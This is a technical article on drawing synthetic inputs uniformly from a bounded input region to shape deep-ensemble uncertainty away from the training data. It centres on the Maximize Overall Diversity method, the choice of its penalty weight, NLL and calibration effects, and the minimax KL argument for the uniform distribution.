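# Uniform sampling of synthetic inputs as a stand-in for out-of-distribution data

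## Why a model's behaviour away from its training data is undetermined

Uniform sampling of synthetic inputs is a way to control or check how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The practitioner sets limits on the inputs that could occur, draws artificial inputs uniformly at random within those limits, and imposes a requirement on the model at those points. Nobody has measured the correct outputs there, so the requirement can't depend on them. For example, the practitioner may require that several models give different answers, or that a prediction never falls as some feature rises.

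Supervised learning fits a function to examples of inputs and their outputs. The examples constrain the function where they lie, but its values elsewhere depend on things that have little to do with the examples, which is why such a technique is needed.

### Many functions for one set of data

Take a regression with one feature, x, and three noise-free training examples: the outputs are 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The straight line f(x) = x passes through all of them. So does

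f(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of the constant c, because the added product is zero at each training input. Between the examples the choice of c hardly matters: at x = 2.5 the curve with c = 0.1 gives 2.46, against 2.5 for the line. At x = 10 the same curve gives 60.4, the curve with c = −0.1 gives −40.4, and the line gives 10. All three have a training error of exactly zero. The construction works for any finite number of examples, and noise in the outputs only widens the choice, since a function then need only pass near the points.

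When several functions fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the model's architecture, its random starting weights, or a penalty on large weights. A preference for simple curves would lead to the line here. That may well be a good preference, but the three examples do not test it.

Measuring a trained model's error on held-out examples does not determine how it behaves away from its training data. Those examples come from the same source as the training data, so functions that agree on data from that source get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) briefly surveys work on this. In 2001, Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) showed that one training procedure can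 produce predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but diverge under stress tests, and concluded that stress tests should be used to choose which predictor to trust.

### Distributions and the bounded region

The training inputs come from the training distribution, P_in. In use, the model may meet inputs from a different distribution, P_out, and these are called out-of-distribution inputs. P_out can overlap with P_in, so an out-of-distribution input may fall among the training examples, where it causes no special difficulty. Problems arise with inputs in regions where P_in assigns little or no probability.

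The bounded region is the set of all inputs that the practitioner considers possible, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If x in the example can only lie between 0 and 10, the region is that interval, and the training examples span a fifth of it. An augmented input is a synthetic input that the practitioner adds during training and that has no measured output. Augmented inputs are drawn from the augmentation distribution, Q. Under uniform augmentation, Q has the same density everywhere in the bounded region, equal to one divided by the region's volume, because the practitioner does not know what P_out will be.

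Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), introduced by Jain, Mueller and colleagues (2019) in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, is the method that most directly uses uniformly sampled synthetic inputs in place of out-of-distribution data. MOD works on ensembles, which can show where the training data leave a model's behaviour undetermined.

### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

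A single network gives one prediction at x = 10, with no sign that networks making different predictions there could fit the data equally well. An ensemble is a set of M models that each fit the same data. In a deep ensemble, the models are neural networks of the same design that differ in their random starting weights and the random order in which they process the examples.

Jain and colleagues use a form of deep ensemble that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. For an input x, network m outputs a mean μ_m(x), its prediction, and a variance σ_m²(x), its estimate of the noise in the measured output. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the M means. Its total variance is the average of the M noise estimates plus the variance of the M means. The variance of the means is the ensemble disagreement.

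Suppose that four networks predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at an input near the training data, and that each estimates a noise variance of 0.02. The ensemble mean is 1.0, the disagreement is 0.02 and the total variance is 0.04. At an input far from the data, the same networks predict −1, 2, 0.5 and 2.5. The mean is again 1.0, so it doesn't distinguish the two inputs, but the disagreement is now 1.875 and the total variance 1.895.

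To score a predicted distribution rather than a single number, Jain and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), both as the training loss of each network and as a test of the finished ensemble. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and an observed output y, it is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A lower NLL is better. The first term grows with the predicted variance, so a wider distribution increases it. The other term divides the squared error by the variance, so the same error adds more to the NLL when the model predicted a narrow distribution. If the observed output at the far input is 3, the ensemble is off by 2 and its NLL is about 2.3. With the total variance of 0.04 that it had near the data, the same error would give an NLL of about 49. If the observed output near the data is 1.1, the ensemble is off by only 0.1 and its NLL is about −0.57. The NLL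 is negative whenever the predicted density at the observed output exceeds one.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats disagreement between an ensemble's networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than noise in the outputs. This works only if the networks differ where knowledge is lacking, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Whether it flags unfamiliar inputs has to be checked case by case.

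### Uncertainty collapse

Jain and colleagues built a small experiment in which the check fails. They generated data from

y = 0.3x + 0.3 sin(2πx) + 0.3 sin(4πx) + ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero (they write it as N(0, 0.02)), and kept training examples from two limited intervals of x only. That leaves a gap in the middle and empty stretches outside. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 units and two outputs, for the mean and the variance. They trained an ordinary deep ensemble of 4 such networks, another of 120, and ensembles of 4 with the MOD penalty, which rewards disagreement at inputs drawn uniformly from the bounded region. They then plotted the predictions with 95% intervals against the true function.

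On the left of the plot, the ordinary ensembles' intervals were too narrow for their errors, even with 120 networks. Jain and colleagues call this failure uncertainty collapse. The networks happen to give similar answers where there are no data, and this agreement makes the ensemble overconfident. With MOD, 4 networks gave more reliable intervals on the left and appropriately wider ones in the central gap. The results also depended on the size of the reward, set by the penalty weight, gamma. With gamma at 3, the ensemble stayed accurate and suitably certain near the training data. At 10, its mean prediction there was still accurate, but its intervals were large everywhere. These results come from one artificial function and were judged from a plot, so they illustrate the failure but provide little evidence of how common it is.

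The paper's main motivation for MOD is that large networks take a lot of compute, so people use few of them, and the variance of a few predictions is a noisy estimate. As a rough illustration, if the predictions at an input were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation computed from four of them would be less than half its true value about one time in seven. With 120 draws, this would almost never happen.

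Chance can explain why the small ensemble agrees on a wrong answer, but hardly why the large one does. If 120 networks agree on a wrong answer, they probably share a tendency towards it. This is not very surprising, because they have the same architecture, data and penalty on large weights. The output layer may also contribute. It uses a sigmoid, which squeezes every value between two limits, so networks that extrapolate steeply in the same direction would end up near the same limit. Adding networks gives a more precise measurement of a shared tendency but does not remove it. A penalty on agreement acts on the tendency itself, which seems to me a better argument for MOD than needing fewer networks.

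Shared tendencies also appear outside toy problems. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that in ensembles of networks that take graphs as input, members with different weights implement nearly the same function. The members still agreed under covariate shift, a change in the input distribution, even though their errors grew. The improvement in negative log-likelihood from using an ensemble stayed below 3%.

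Kirsch uses a similar name, epistemic uncertainty collapse, for a different effect. He grouped networks into sub-ensembles, averaged the predictions within each, and measured the disagreement between the averages. In one test, a regression on four training points from a noisy sine curve, he used ten sub-ensembles of 1 to 64 networks each. The disagreement shrank as the sub-ensembles grew, because averages over more networks approach the same limit. He suspects that very wide networks average internally in a similar way. Jain and colleagues' collapse concerns individual networks and needs no averaging.

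In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) confirmed that ensembles of image classifiers disagree more on out-of-distribution images than on familiar ones. But when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the difference nearly vanished. In their experiments, then, disagreement added little to the warning that the single networks already gave. Their test sets were mostly new or corrupted photographs of the same kinds of object, which are closer to the training data than inputs from an empty region of the input space. They also did not train the networks to disagree.

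### Asking something of the model without a label

Uniform augmentation uses the same freedom that causes the problem, which is that models can fit the training data and still differ away from it. In the example with three points, the curves with c = 0.1 and c = −0.1 both fit the training data perfectly and differ by about 100 at x = 10. A reward for disagreement at x = 10 can therefore move two models towards these curves without increasing their training error. Real networks are less flexible than this, and too strong a reward also affects predictions near the training data, as happened with gamma at 10. The reward directly changes how much uncertainty the ensemble reports at x = 10, but it contains no information about the correct output there.

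Unlike uniform sampling, ordinary data augmentation starts from a training example. It alters the input in a way that should not change the answer and keeps the label, so a slightly tilted photograph of a dog is still labelled as a dog. Adversarial training, one of the methods Jain and colleagues compare with MOD, works similarly. It shifts a training input a small distance in the direction that raises the loss and assumes that the output stays the same. This assumption is reasonable only for small changes, so the new points stay close to the old ones and do not fill the empty parts of the region.

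Synthetic points can also carry an invented output. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives an example from linear regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the squared error. For centred data with p features, adding p fake examples has the same effect, if each lies on a different feature's axis at a distance √λ from the origin and has output zero. The model's prediction at the fake example for feature j is √λ times the coefficient β_j, so its squared error is λβ_j². These errors sum to exactly the ridge penalty, so penalising the coefficients also pulls the model's predictions at those p points towards zero.

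Regularization keeps a fitted model from becoming too complex or variable, usually by penalizing its representation, such as its coefficients. In *Prediction-based regularization using data augmented regression*, Hooker and Rosset (2012) proposed regularizing with prior knowledge or expectations about what the model should predict. They argued that people can interpret such a penalty more easily and that it gives explicit control over how the model extrapolates into the parts of the input space that matter. They showed that in many cases one can implement it by adding Monte Carlo pseudo-data (randomly generated synthetic points) to the dataset, and named the method data augmented regression.

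They considered it especially important to control extrapolation when there are many features, because new points then usually require it. Suppose the features are independent and continuous, and there are 99 training examples. A new input from the same distribution has a 2% chance of falling outside the observed range of any given feature. With 100 features, it has about an 87% chance of falling outside the range of at least one, so extrapolation is routine even when P_out equals P_in.

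Hooker and Rosset analysed the method's large-sample behaviour for linear and nearest-neighbour regression and applied the method to simulated and real data. They report that it controlled the variance of extrapolation and maintained predictive accuracy, often improving it. Jain and colleagues credit them with the idea of considering all possible inputs, though for a purpose other than estimating uncertainty.

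## How uniform points enter the training of an ensemble

MOD keeps the ordinary training loss of a deep ensemble and subtracts a reward for disagreement. Jain and colleagues minimise

L_in − gamma × L_out.

L_in is the training loss for inputs from P_in, averaged over the M networks. L_out is the expected ensemble disagreement at inputs from Q, which is uniform over the bounded region. The total loss is L_in minus gamma times L_out, so more disagreement at those inputs lowers it. The practitioner chooses gamma, a positive number that sets the weight of disagreement relative to the training loss. At gamma = 2, raising the expected disagreement by 0.01 offsets a rise of 0.02 in the training loss.

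### One training step

The algorithm estimates both terms from samples. It gives the M networks random starting weights and then repeats these steps up to a set number of iterations:

1. Draw a batch of B training examples with their measured outputs.
2. Draw B augmented inputs uniformly at random from the bounded region.
3. Compute each network's loss on the training examples, and the ensemble disagreement at each augmented input.
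4. Change each network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers its average loss minus gamma times the average disagreement.

The augmented inputs are new at every step. Some of them land among the training inputs, and the algorithm leaves them in.

The objective weights each network's own loss by 1/M, because L_in averages over the M networks, but the algorithm omits this factor. With four networks, a gamma of 10 in the algorithm therefore has the same effect as a gamma of 2.5 in the objective. The calculations below use the objective's scale.

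Suppose the four networks predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 at one augmented input. The variance of these predictions is 0.000125, so with gamma at 1 this input barely lowers the total. If the networks predicted 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the variance would be 0.0725, which is 580 times as large.

The derivative of the variance with respect to one network's prediction is 2/M times the difference between that prediction and the mean. For the four close predictions, this gives −0.0075, −0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0075. Since the algorithm raises the variance, it pushes 0.49 and 0.50 down and 0.51 and 0.52 up. These pushes add up to zero, so they would not change the ensemble mean if each prediction could move freely. If all four predictions were identical, there would be no push. The random starting weights create the first small differences and determine which networks' predictions go up and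 which go down.

### Why the outputs need limits

The push gets stronger as the predictions separate. A prediction of 0.9 in the wider set gets a push of 0.175, over twenty times the push on a prediction of 0.52 in the close set. If each step moved the predictions directly and made every distance from the mean 10% larger, the variance of the close set would pass 0.0725 after 34 steps and 20,000 after 100. In a region without training examples, no loss counteracts this, so the objective could fall without limit.

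Jain and colleagues therefore assume that the outputs have been scaled to a bounded range, which is 0 to 1 for the sigmoid outputs in most of their experiments. The variance of such predictions is at most 0.25, so the reward is at most a quarter of gamma. The sigmoid also flattens near its limits, so the gradient on the weights shrinks as a prediction approaches 0 or 1.

Another solution is a reward for disagreement that levels off by itself. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble method called DENN, which first trains one reference model on the data and then penalises the other models for resembling it at chosen points. If a model's prediction differs from the reference by d, the penalty is exp(−d²/2δ²), where the practitioner sets the distance δ. The penalty is 1 when the two agree, 0.61 when they differ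 by δ and 0.01 when they differ by 3δ, so moving further apart than that reduces the penalty very little.

Some measures of diversity can grow without limit even when the networks' outputs are bounded. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) defines diversity as the average loss of the individual networks minus the loss of their averaged prediction. It proves that an objective which rewards this quantity with a weight above one has no lower bound if the loss can grow without limit. The result covers classifiers, even though probabilities lie between 0 and 1, because the usual classification loss goes to infinity as the probability of the correct class goes to zero. MOD instead rewards the variance of the predictions, which is bounded when the predictions are.

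### Where disagreement pays

The uniform points also cover the training region, so the training loss and the reward conflict there. Jain and colleagues say that a sufficiently small gamma lets the ensemble recover the right answers on the training distribution. They do not say how small, but one can work it out for a simplified case with squared error instead of NLL, unlimited training data, and models so flexible that a prediction at one input does not constrain predictions at nearby inputs.

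Let p and q be the densities of P_in and Q at an input x, f the correct mean output there, and V the ensemble disagreement. The calculation needs one identity, the ambiguity decomposition, in which the average squared error of the individual predictions equals the squared error of their mean plus V. Reeve and Brown (2018) credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*. For predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and a correct output of 0.6, the average squared error is 0.075. The mean is off by 0.05, so its squared error is 0.0025, and V is the remaining 0.0725.

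In the objective, the squared error at x counts with weight p and the reward with weight gamma times q. Apart from a constant due to noise, the input x therefore contributes

p (mean − f)² + (p − gamma q) V.

Fully flexible models can minimise this total separately at every input. Where p is greater than gamma q, disagreement raises the total, so it is lowest when every model predicts f. Where p is smaller, disagreement lowers the total, and the models' predictions move to the limits of their output range.

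If the bounded region runs from 0 to 10 and the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, then q is 0.1 throughout the region, while p is 0.25 up to 4 and zero beyond. Where there is training data, the coefficient of V is 0.25 − 0.1 gamma, so the ensemble fits the data only if gamma is below 2.5. Beyond x = 4, any positive gamma produces the greatest possible disagreement.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. Suppose f is 0.8 and a large ensemble has outputs between 0 and 1. At gamma = 2.4, all the models predict 0.8. At 2.6, about 79% of them predict 1 and the rest predict 0. The standard deviation of the predictions rises from zero to 0.41, but their mean barely changes, from 0.8 to 0.79. The toy experiment of Jain and colleagues showed the same pattern when gamma was too large. Much larger values also make the mean inaccurate. At gamma = 10, it would be about 0.58.

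Because the threshold depends on density, sparse parts of the training data count as outside. Suppose the training inputs instead follow a normal distribution centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 1. With gamma at 1, the objective rewards disagreement wherever p is below 0.1. This covers everything more than about 1.7 from the centre, including nearly 10% of the training examples. Lowering gamma to 0.1 moves the threshold out to 2.7 from the centre and leaves 0.7% of the examples beyond it. The flexible models stop fitting the examples beyond the threshold altogether, whereas it would make sense for them to become a little less certain where examples are few.

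The formula also covers negative correlation learning, an older method that, like MOD-in, rewards disagreement at the training inputs. In that case q equals p, so the threshold is gamma = 1 at every input. This agrees with a result cited by Reeve and Brown that the ensemble's weights diverge when the diversity weight exceeds one. They also prove that, for linear models built on fixed features, the best diversity weight is strictly below one when the data are noisy. In MOD the equivalent diversity weight is gamma q / p, which varies between inputs. In the example with evenly spread data, gamma = 1 corresponds to a diversity weight of 0.4 in the region that contains data and an infinite weight outside it.

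### What changes with NLL

With NLL, the threshold depends on the noise in the outputs. If the noise has variance s² and every network predicts that variance correctly, the loss divides each squared error by 2s². The largest harmless gamma then seems to rise from p/q to p/(2s²q). For s² = 0.02, the example's threshold would rise from 2.5 to 62.5. This helps explain why Jain and colleagues could try values of gamma as high as 50 and 80.

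However, a network can also reduce the loss from its errors by predicting more noise. If its prediction is off by d, the predicted variance that minimises its loss is s² + d². The error then adds only ½ log(1 + d²/s²) to the loss, while the reward for disagreement grows with d². In the example, if f = 0.5 and outputs lie between 0 and 1, agreement stops being the best solution at a gamma of about 13. Above that, the total is lower if half the networks predict 0, the other half predict 1, and all of them predict a lot of noise.

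Small disagreements still die out for gamma up to 62.5, so between 13 and 62.5 there are two stable outcomes, and the course of training determines which one the ensemble reaches. At gamma = 20, networks that start evenly on both sides of f return to it if they are less than about 0.21 away, and go to the limits if they are further away.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied this weakness of NLL in single networks, without any reward for disagreement. The gradient of NLL with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. A network that predicts a high variance where it fits badly therefore learns little from those examples, and the bad fit persists. In their test, a network trained with NLL still hadn't fitted a simple sine curve after ten million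 updates, while the same network trained with squared error reached the best fit in a hundred thousand.

Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by a power of the predicted variance, which restores some or all of the example's lost influence on the fit. It might also make MOD less likely to underfit sparse data, though Jain and colleagues used plain NLL.

### What changes with smooth networks

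MOD would fail if its models were fully flexible. Training data are separate points, so such models would fit each point and disagree as much as possible at every other input, even one right beside a training point. MOD works only because a network's prediction can't change much over a short distance, so the density p in the formula is best read as an average over that distance.

Smoothness also produces the gradual rise in uncertainty that people expect away from the data. In the example, let f be 0.5 on the data, and suppose no model's prediction can change by more than 0.1 per unit of x. If half the models turn upwards at x = 4 and half turn downwards, all as steeply as this allows, V is 0.01 at x = 5, 0.09 at x = 7, and its maximum of 0.25 at x = 9. DENN relies on a similar effect. It imposes disagreement at points near the boundary of the training data, and the disagreement spreads outwards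 from there.

But separating before the data end increases the models' reward, since it raises V over most of the empty stretch. With squared error, the total is lowest if they start to separate √(10 gamma) before x = 4, which is at x = 3 for a gamma of 0.1 and at x = 2 for a gamma of 0.4. So any positive gamma causes some damage near the edge of the data, even if it is far below the threshold of 2.5. This damage starts out very small because the separation grows slowly from zero.

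### Choosing gamma

Jain and colleagues recommend the largest gamma that does not worsen predictive performance on held-out examples from the training distribution. In their experiments, however, they chose the gamma with the best NLL on the validation set.

Across 9 standard regression datasets and 38 datasets of protein–DNA binding, gamma generally did not harm in-distribution NLL until it got too large, after which it fairly consistently made the NLL worse. A well-chosen gamma sometimes improved the NLL slightly. This improvement may have the same cause as in negative correlation learning, where a moderate reward for disagreement lets small networks specialise and correct each other's errors. Reeve and Brown report that the test error of such ensembles typically falls at first as the diversity weight rises, then climbs sharply as the weight nears one.

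Jeffares and colleagues describe learner collusion, in which networks shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the mean. When they trained ensembles directly on the error of the averaged prediction, using four tabular datasets, constant shifts of this kind accounted for around half of the apparent diversity. The error of the ensemble mean doesn't reveal these shifts, but the average loss of the individual networks and the NLL of the whole ensemble both do, so those two are safer held-out scores for choosing gamma.

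Held-out examples can show that gamma is too large, but they contain almost no information about whether it is large enough, because two values may give the same held-out loss and very different disagreement far from the data. Choosing the largest gamma that doesn't increase held-out loss assumes that more disagreement far from the data is better. If gamma is instead chosen by the best validation score, the choice may depend on small, possibly random, differences on familiar data.

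de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, object that tuning such a weight on held-out data takes a lot of time and often penalises diversity. Their own method, DARE, has no weight to tune. It pushes the networks' weights towards larger values while the training loss is below a threshold, and stops pushing while the loss is above it. They set the threshold 25% above the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble, so they deliberately accepted a somewhat worse fit. In a test on images from unfamiliar traffic cameras, in-distribution NLL worsened from 1.03 to 1.18, while out-of-distribution NLL improved from 6.04 to 3.64. A rule that tolerates no loss on familiar data would have excluded that trade. The same on-off switch could in principle control MOD's reward.

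A gamma that suits small networks may not suit large ones. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers and found that making the individual networks less accurate in exchange for diversity could help small networks but harmed large ones. Most of the networks Jain and colleagues trained were as small as those in their toy experiment.

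### What happens as data accumulate

L_in is an average over examples, so it does not grow with the number of examples, N. At a fixed gamma, the reward therefore has the same weight relative to L_in with a million examples as with three hundred. Reducing the reward's influence requires a smaller gamma.

Jain and colleagues state that the gamma chosen by their rule goes to zero as N goes to infinity, provided that P_in covers the whole region and the networks can approximate any function. The pointwise formula gives a different limit. Any gamma below the smallest value of p/q leaves the fit intact, so the largest harmless gamma approaches that value. That minimum is zero only if the training density gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. If p never falls below 0.02 in the region from 0 to 10, gamma could stay close to 0.2. Jain and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds, since p then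 exceeds gamma q everywhere and the disagreement between the networks disappears even if gamma does not go to zero.

### Computing cost

Drawing a uniform point takes negligible, constant time. Most of the extra computation comes from each network processing B augmented inputs on top of its B training examples at every step. Jain and colleagues expect this to use more memory but add only marginally to training time, because the hardware processes the inputs of a batch in parallel. This is plausible for their small networks, but if the ordinary batch already uses the processor fully, twice as many inputs would take about twice as long.

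MOD also requires the networks to train side by side, because each network's update uses the other networks' current predictions at the same augmented inputs. They exchange only M × B numbers per step. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble can train on separate machines at different times, and so can those of a DARE ensemble, because the DARE term depends on one network's weights alone. After training, a MOD ensemble takes the same computation to run as any other ensemble of its size.

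Most of the compute usually goes to the ensemble itself. A last-layer ensemble avoids most of this by sharing one network body among several output layers, called heads. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that shared gradients can pull the heads towards a single function, so that their disagreement collapses. Its own method, which acts directly on the predictions, recovered much of the diversity of ten full networks while using only one body. Its calibration fell between that of a full ensemble and that of a simpler last-layer method. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related design that penalises the heads for making similar predictions on a chosen set of samples, which could be uniform points.

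### Large disagreement and calibrated uncertainty

An ensemble is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often outcomes occur. For example, about 95% of observed outputs should fall inside its 95% intervals. For predictions between 0 and 1, L_out is greatest when half the models predict 0 and half predict 1, regardless of the true outputs. Four networks that predict 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, which none of them predicts, and a standard deviation of 0.5. MOD treats these predictions as one normal distribution, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 1.48 even before adding noise. This interval contains every possible output, so its true coverage is 100%.

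Such an ensemble can still get a good NLL. Suppose the outputs in an empty region are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 0.083. With a mean prediction of 0.5, the expected NLL is 0.18 if the ensemble predicts exactly this variance, 0.39 if it predicts the exaggerated variance of 0.25, and 18.6 if it has collapsed to a total variance of 0.002. NLL penalizes overconfidence so much more than excessive caution that widening the intervals away from the data can greatly improve it. A better out-of-distribution NLL is therefore weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. A calibration curve, which compares stated with observed coverage, would show the excess width.

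The size of the disagreement also depends on the output range, which is a convention. If outputs could range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the standard deviation at the extremes would be three times as large for the same data. If V is at its maximum throughout the empty region, it can't indicate which of two unfamiliar inputs is further from the data, so any such ranking depends on the smoothness of the networks.

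*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes it as a principle that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest where there are no training data, and finds that several kinds of classifier violate this principle when data are scarce. It proposes a loss that deliberately makes the members of an ensemble disagree. The principle supports training the members to disagree, but it does not determine how quickly uncertainty should fall as examples accumulate.

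Ordinary ensembles have a similar problem of scale. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) compares their disagreement with an exact Bayesian calculation that uses a normal prior over the weights, with standard deviation τ. In the case it analyses, the ensemble misstates the variance by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α would quadruple the reported variance without any new evidence. MOD makes the disagreement depend less on α and more on gamma and the output limits set by the practitioner.

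## The worst-case argument for the uniform distribution

Jain and colleagues justify their choice of Q with a theorem. Because P_out is unknown, they look for the Q whose largest possible distance from P_out is smallest, and they prove that it is the uniform distribution. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than one might expect.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The theorem measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a finite set of inputs, the divergence of P from Q is

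KL(P||Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An input with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose there are three possible inputs, A, B and C, so the uniform distribution Q gives each a probability of 1/3. If P gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then A adds 0.8 × log 2.4 = 0.70 to the divergence, and B and C add 0.1 × log 0.3 = −0.12 each, for a total of 0.46 nats. If P always produces A, the divergence is log 3, or 1.10 nats. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same.

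The order matters, because exchanging P and Q in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.46. The divergence is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an input to which Q gives none. This follows from the convention in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) that a positive number divided by zero is infinite.

### The proof for a finite number of inputs

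According to Theorem 1 of Jain and colleagues, the uniform Q minimises the largest value of KL(P_out||Q), where P_out can be any distribution on the bounded region. This largest value is what an opponent would achieve by seeing Q and then choosing the P_out furthest from it.

With N possible inputs, the divergence splits into two sums:

KL(P_out||Q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log(1/q(x)).

The first sum is never positive, because probabilities are at most 1. The second is an average of log(1/q(x)), so its largest possible value is log(1/q(x)) at the input where q is smallest. The opponent reaches this limit by putting all the probability on that one input, which makes the first sum zero. The worst case therefore depends only on the smallest probability Q assigns to any input.

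The uniform Q gives each of the N inputs probability 1/N, so its worst-case divergence is log N. Any other Q must give some input a probability below 1/N, because its probabilities add up to one, and this makes its worst case larger. For example, if Q gives three inputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the opponent always produces the third, and the divergence is log 10 = 2.30 nats, compared with log 3 = 1.10 nats for the uniform Q.

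### The proof for densities

For continuous inputs, the paper says only that the proof is similar, but the proof needs one more assumption. If the opponent can make P_out as concentrated as he likes, every Q is equally bad. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if P is Q restricted to some part A of the region, the divergence is −log Q(A), which grows without limit as the opponent makes A smaller. The theorem therefore considers only densities between two limits, a and b.

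Let the region have volume v, so that the uniform density is 1/v, and let a be below this and b above it. The two sums become integrals. If Q is uniform, the second one equals log v for every P_out, so the opponent can only raise the integral of p log p. This function curves upwards, so moving probability from a thinner place to a thicker one always raises the integral. The opponent keeps doing this until the density is b on a fraction λ of the region and a on the rest. The total probability must be one, which gives

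λ = (1/v − a) / (b − a).

The location of the high-density part doesn't matter. If the region runs from 0 to 10, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, then λ is 1/6. The opponent puts 83% of the probability into a sixth of the interval, and the divergence is 1.07 nats.

If Q is not uniform, the opponent puts the thick part where Q is thinnest. The integral of p log p stays the same. The other integral is an average of log(1/q) that gives extra weight to the thin places, so it is at least as large as the plain average over the region. That plain average is greater than log v because the logarithm curves downwards (Jensen's inequality), so the worst case is larger than for the uniform Q. For example, if Q has density 0.15 on the left half of the interval and 0.05 on the right half, the opponent puts the thick part on the right, and the divergence is 1.66, compared with 1.07 for the uniform Q.

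The practitioner doesn't need to know a or b to use this result, since the uniform Q is best for every such pair. But the size of the worst case depends on them. With a = 0, it is log(bv), which is 1.61 nats in the example and grows without limit as b grows.

### How close the best distribution is

Jain and colleagues write that the uniform distribution "most closely approximates" all possible out-of-distribution distributions in the minimax sense, meaning that it has the smallest worst-case distance from them. That distance can still be very large. In their experiments on protein binding, an input is a DNA sequence of eight bases. There are about 32,000 such inputs if a sequence and its reverse complement count as one, so the worst-case distance is log 32,000, or 10.4 nats. With 100 binary features, there are 2^100 possible inputs and the worst-case distance is 69 nats.

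Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of the two densities. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that this takes about e^KL draws, as long as the logarithm of the ratio varies little. That is about 32,000 draws for the DNA sequences and about 10^30 for the binary features.

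These figures make sense if the opponent's P_out always produces the same sequence. A uniform draw produces that sequence once in 32,000 times on average, and after 32,000 draws there is still a 37% chance that it has never come up. With the binary features, a computer making a billion draws a second would need about 40 trillion years to make 2^100 draws.

When P_out can be any distribution, the uniform Q is the best choice because every other Q has an even worse worst case. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) treats the smallest achievable worst case as a measure of how rich a set of distributions is, since a richer set is harder to represent with a single distribution. In this sense, log N measures how little the practitioner has assumed about P_out.

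KL divergence also ignores similarity between inputs. A sequence one base away from a drawn one counts as no closer than any other, and shuffling the sequences in the same way for both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged. Because MOD's networks are smooth, uniform sampling may work much better than one would expect from 10.4 nats, but the theorem doesn't take smoothness into account.

### Older results behind the theorem

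The uniform distribution is the best worst-case choice because of symmetry. If the opponent may choose any distribution, all inputs are interchangeable, and a Q that favours some of them lets the opponent choose a distribution farther from Q by concentrating on the others. The same reasoning works for many other measures of distance. With continuous inputs, the argument relies on volume, so it also depends on the units of the features.

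The discrete result is a special case of a theorem that Topsøe proved forty years earlier in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979). In his game, an observer chooses a code for the possible outcomes, and nature chooses a distribution from a given set. The observer's loss is the average length of the code words, so frequent outcomes should get short words. Each code corresponds to a distribution Q, where the word for x has length log(1/q(x)).

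Topsøe assumed that the set contains all mixtures of its members and that their entropy, the average of log(1/p(x)) under P, has an upper limit. He proved that the observer then has exactly one best code. If some member of the set has the greatest entropy, the best code corresponds to that member. If the set contains all distributions on N outcomes, that member is the uniform distribution, and the observer's average code length is log N.

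*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) extends this connection to other kinds of loss. It also discusses the redundancy-capacity theorem, a version with KL divergence as the loss that information theorists have known since the 1970s. In that version, the best Q is typically a weighted mixture of the candidates for P_out, and every candidate with a positive weight is equally far from Q. Theorem 1 is the case in which the candidates are the N distributions that always produce the same input.

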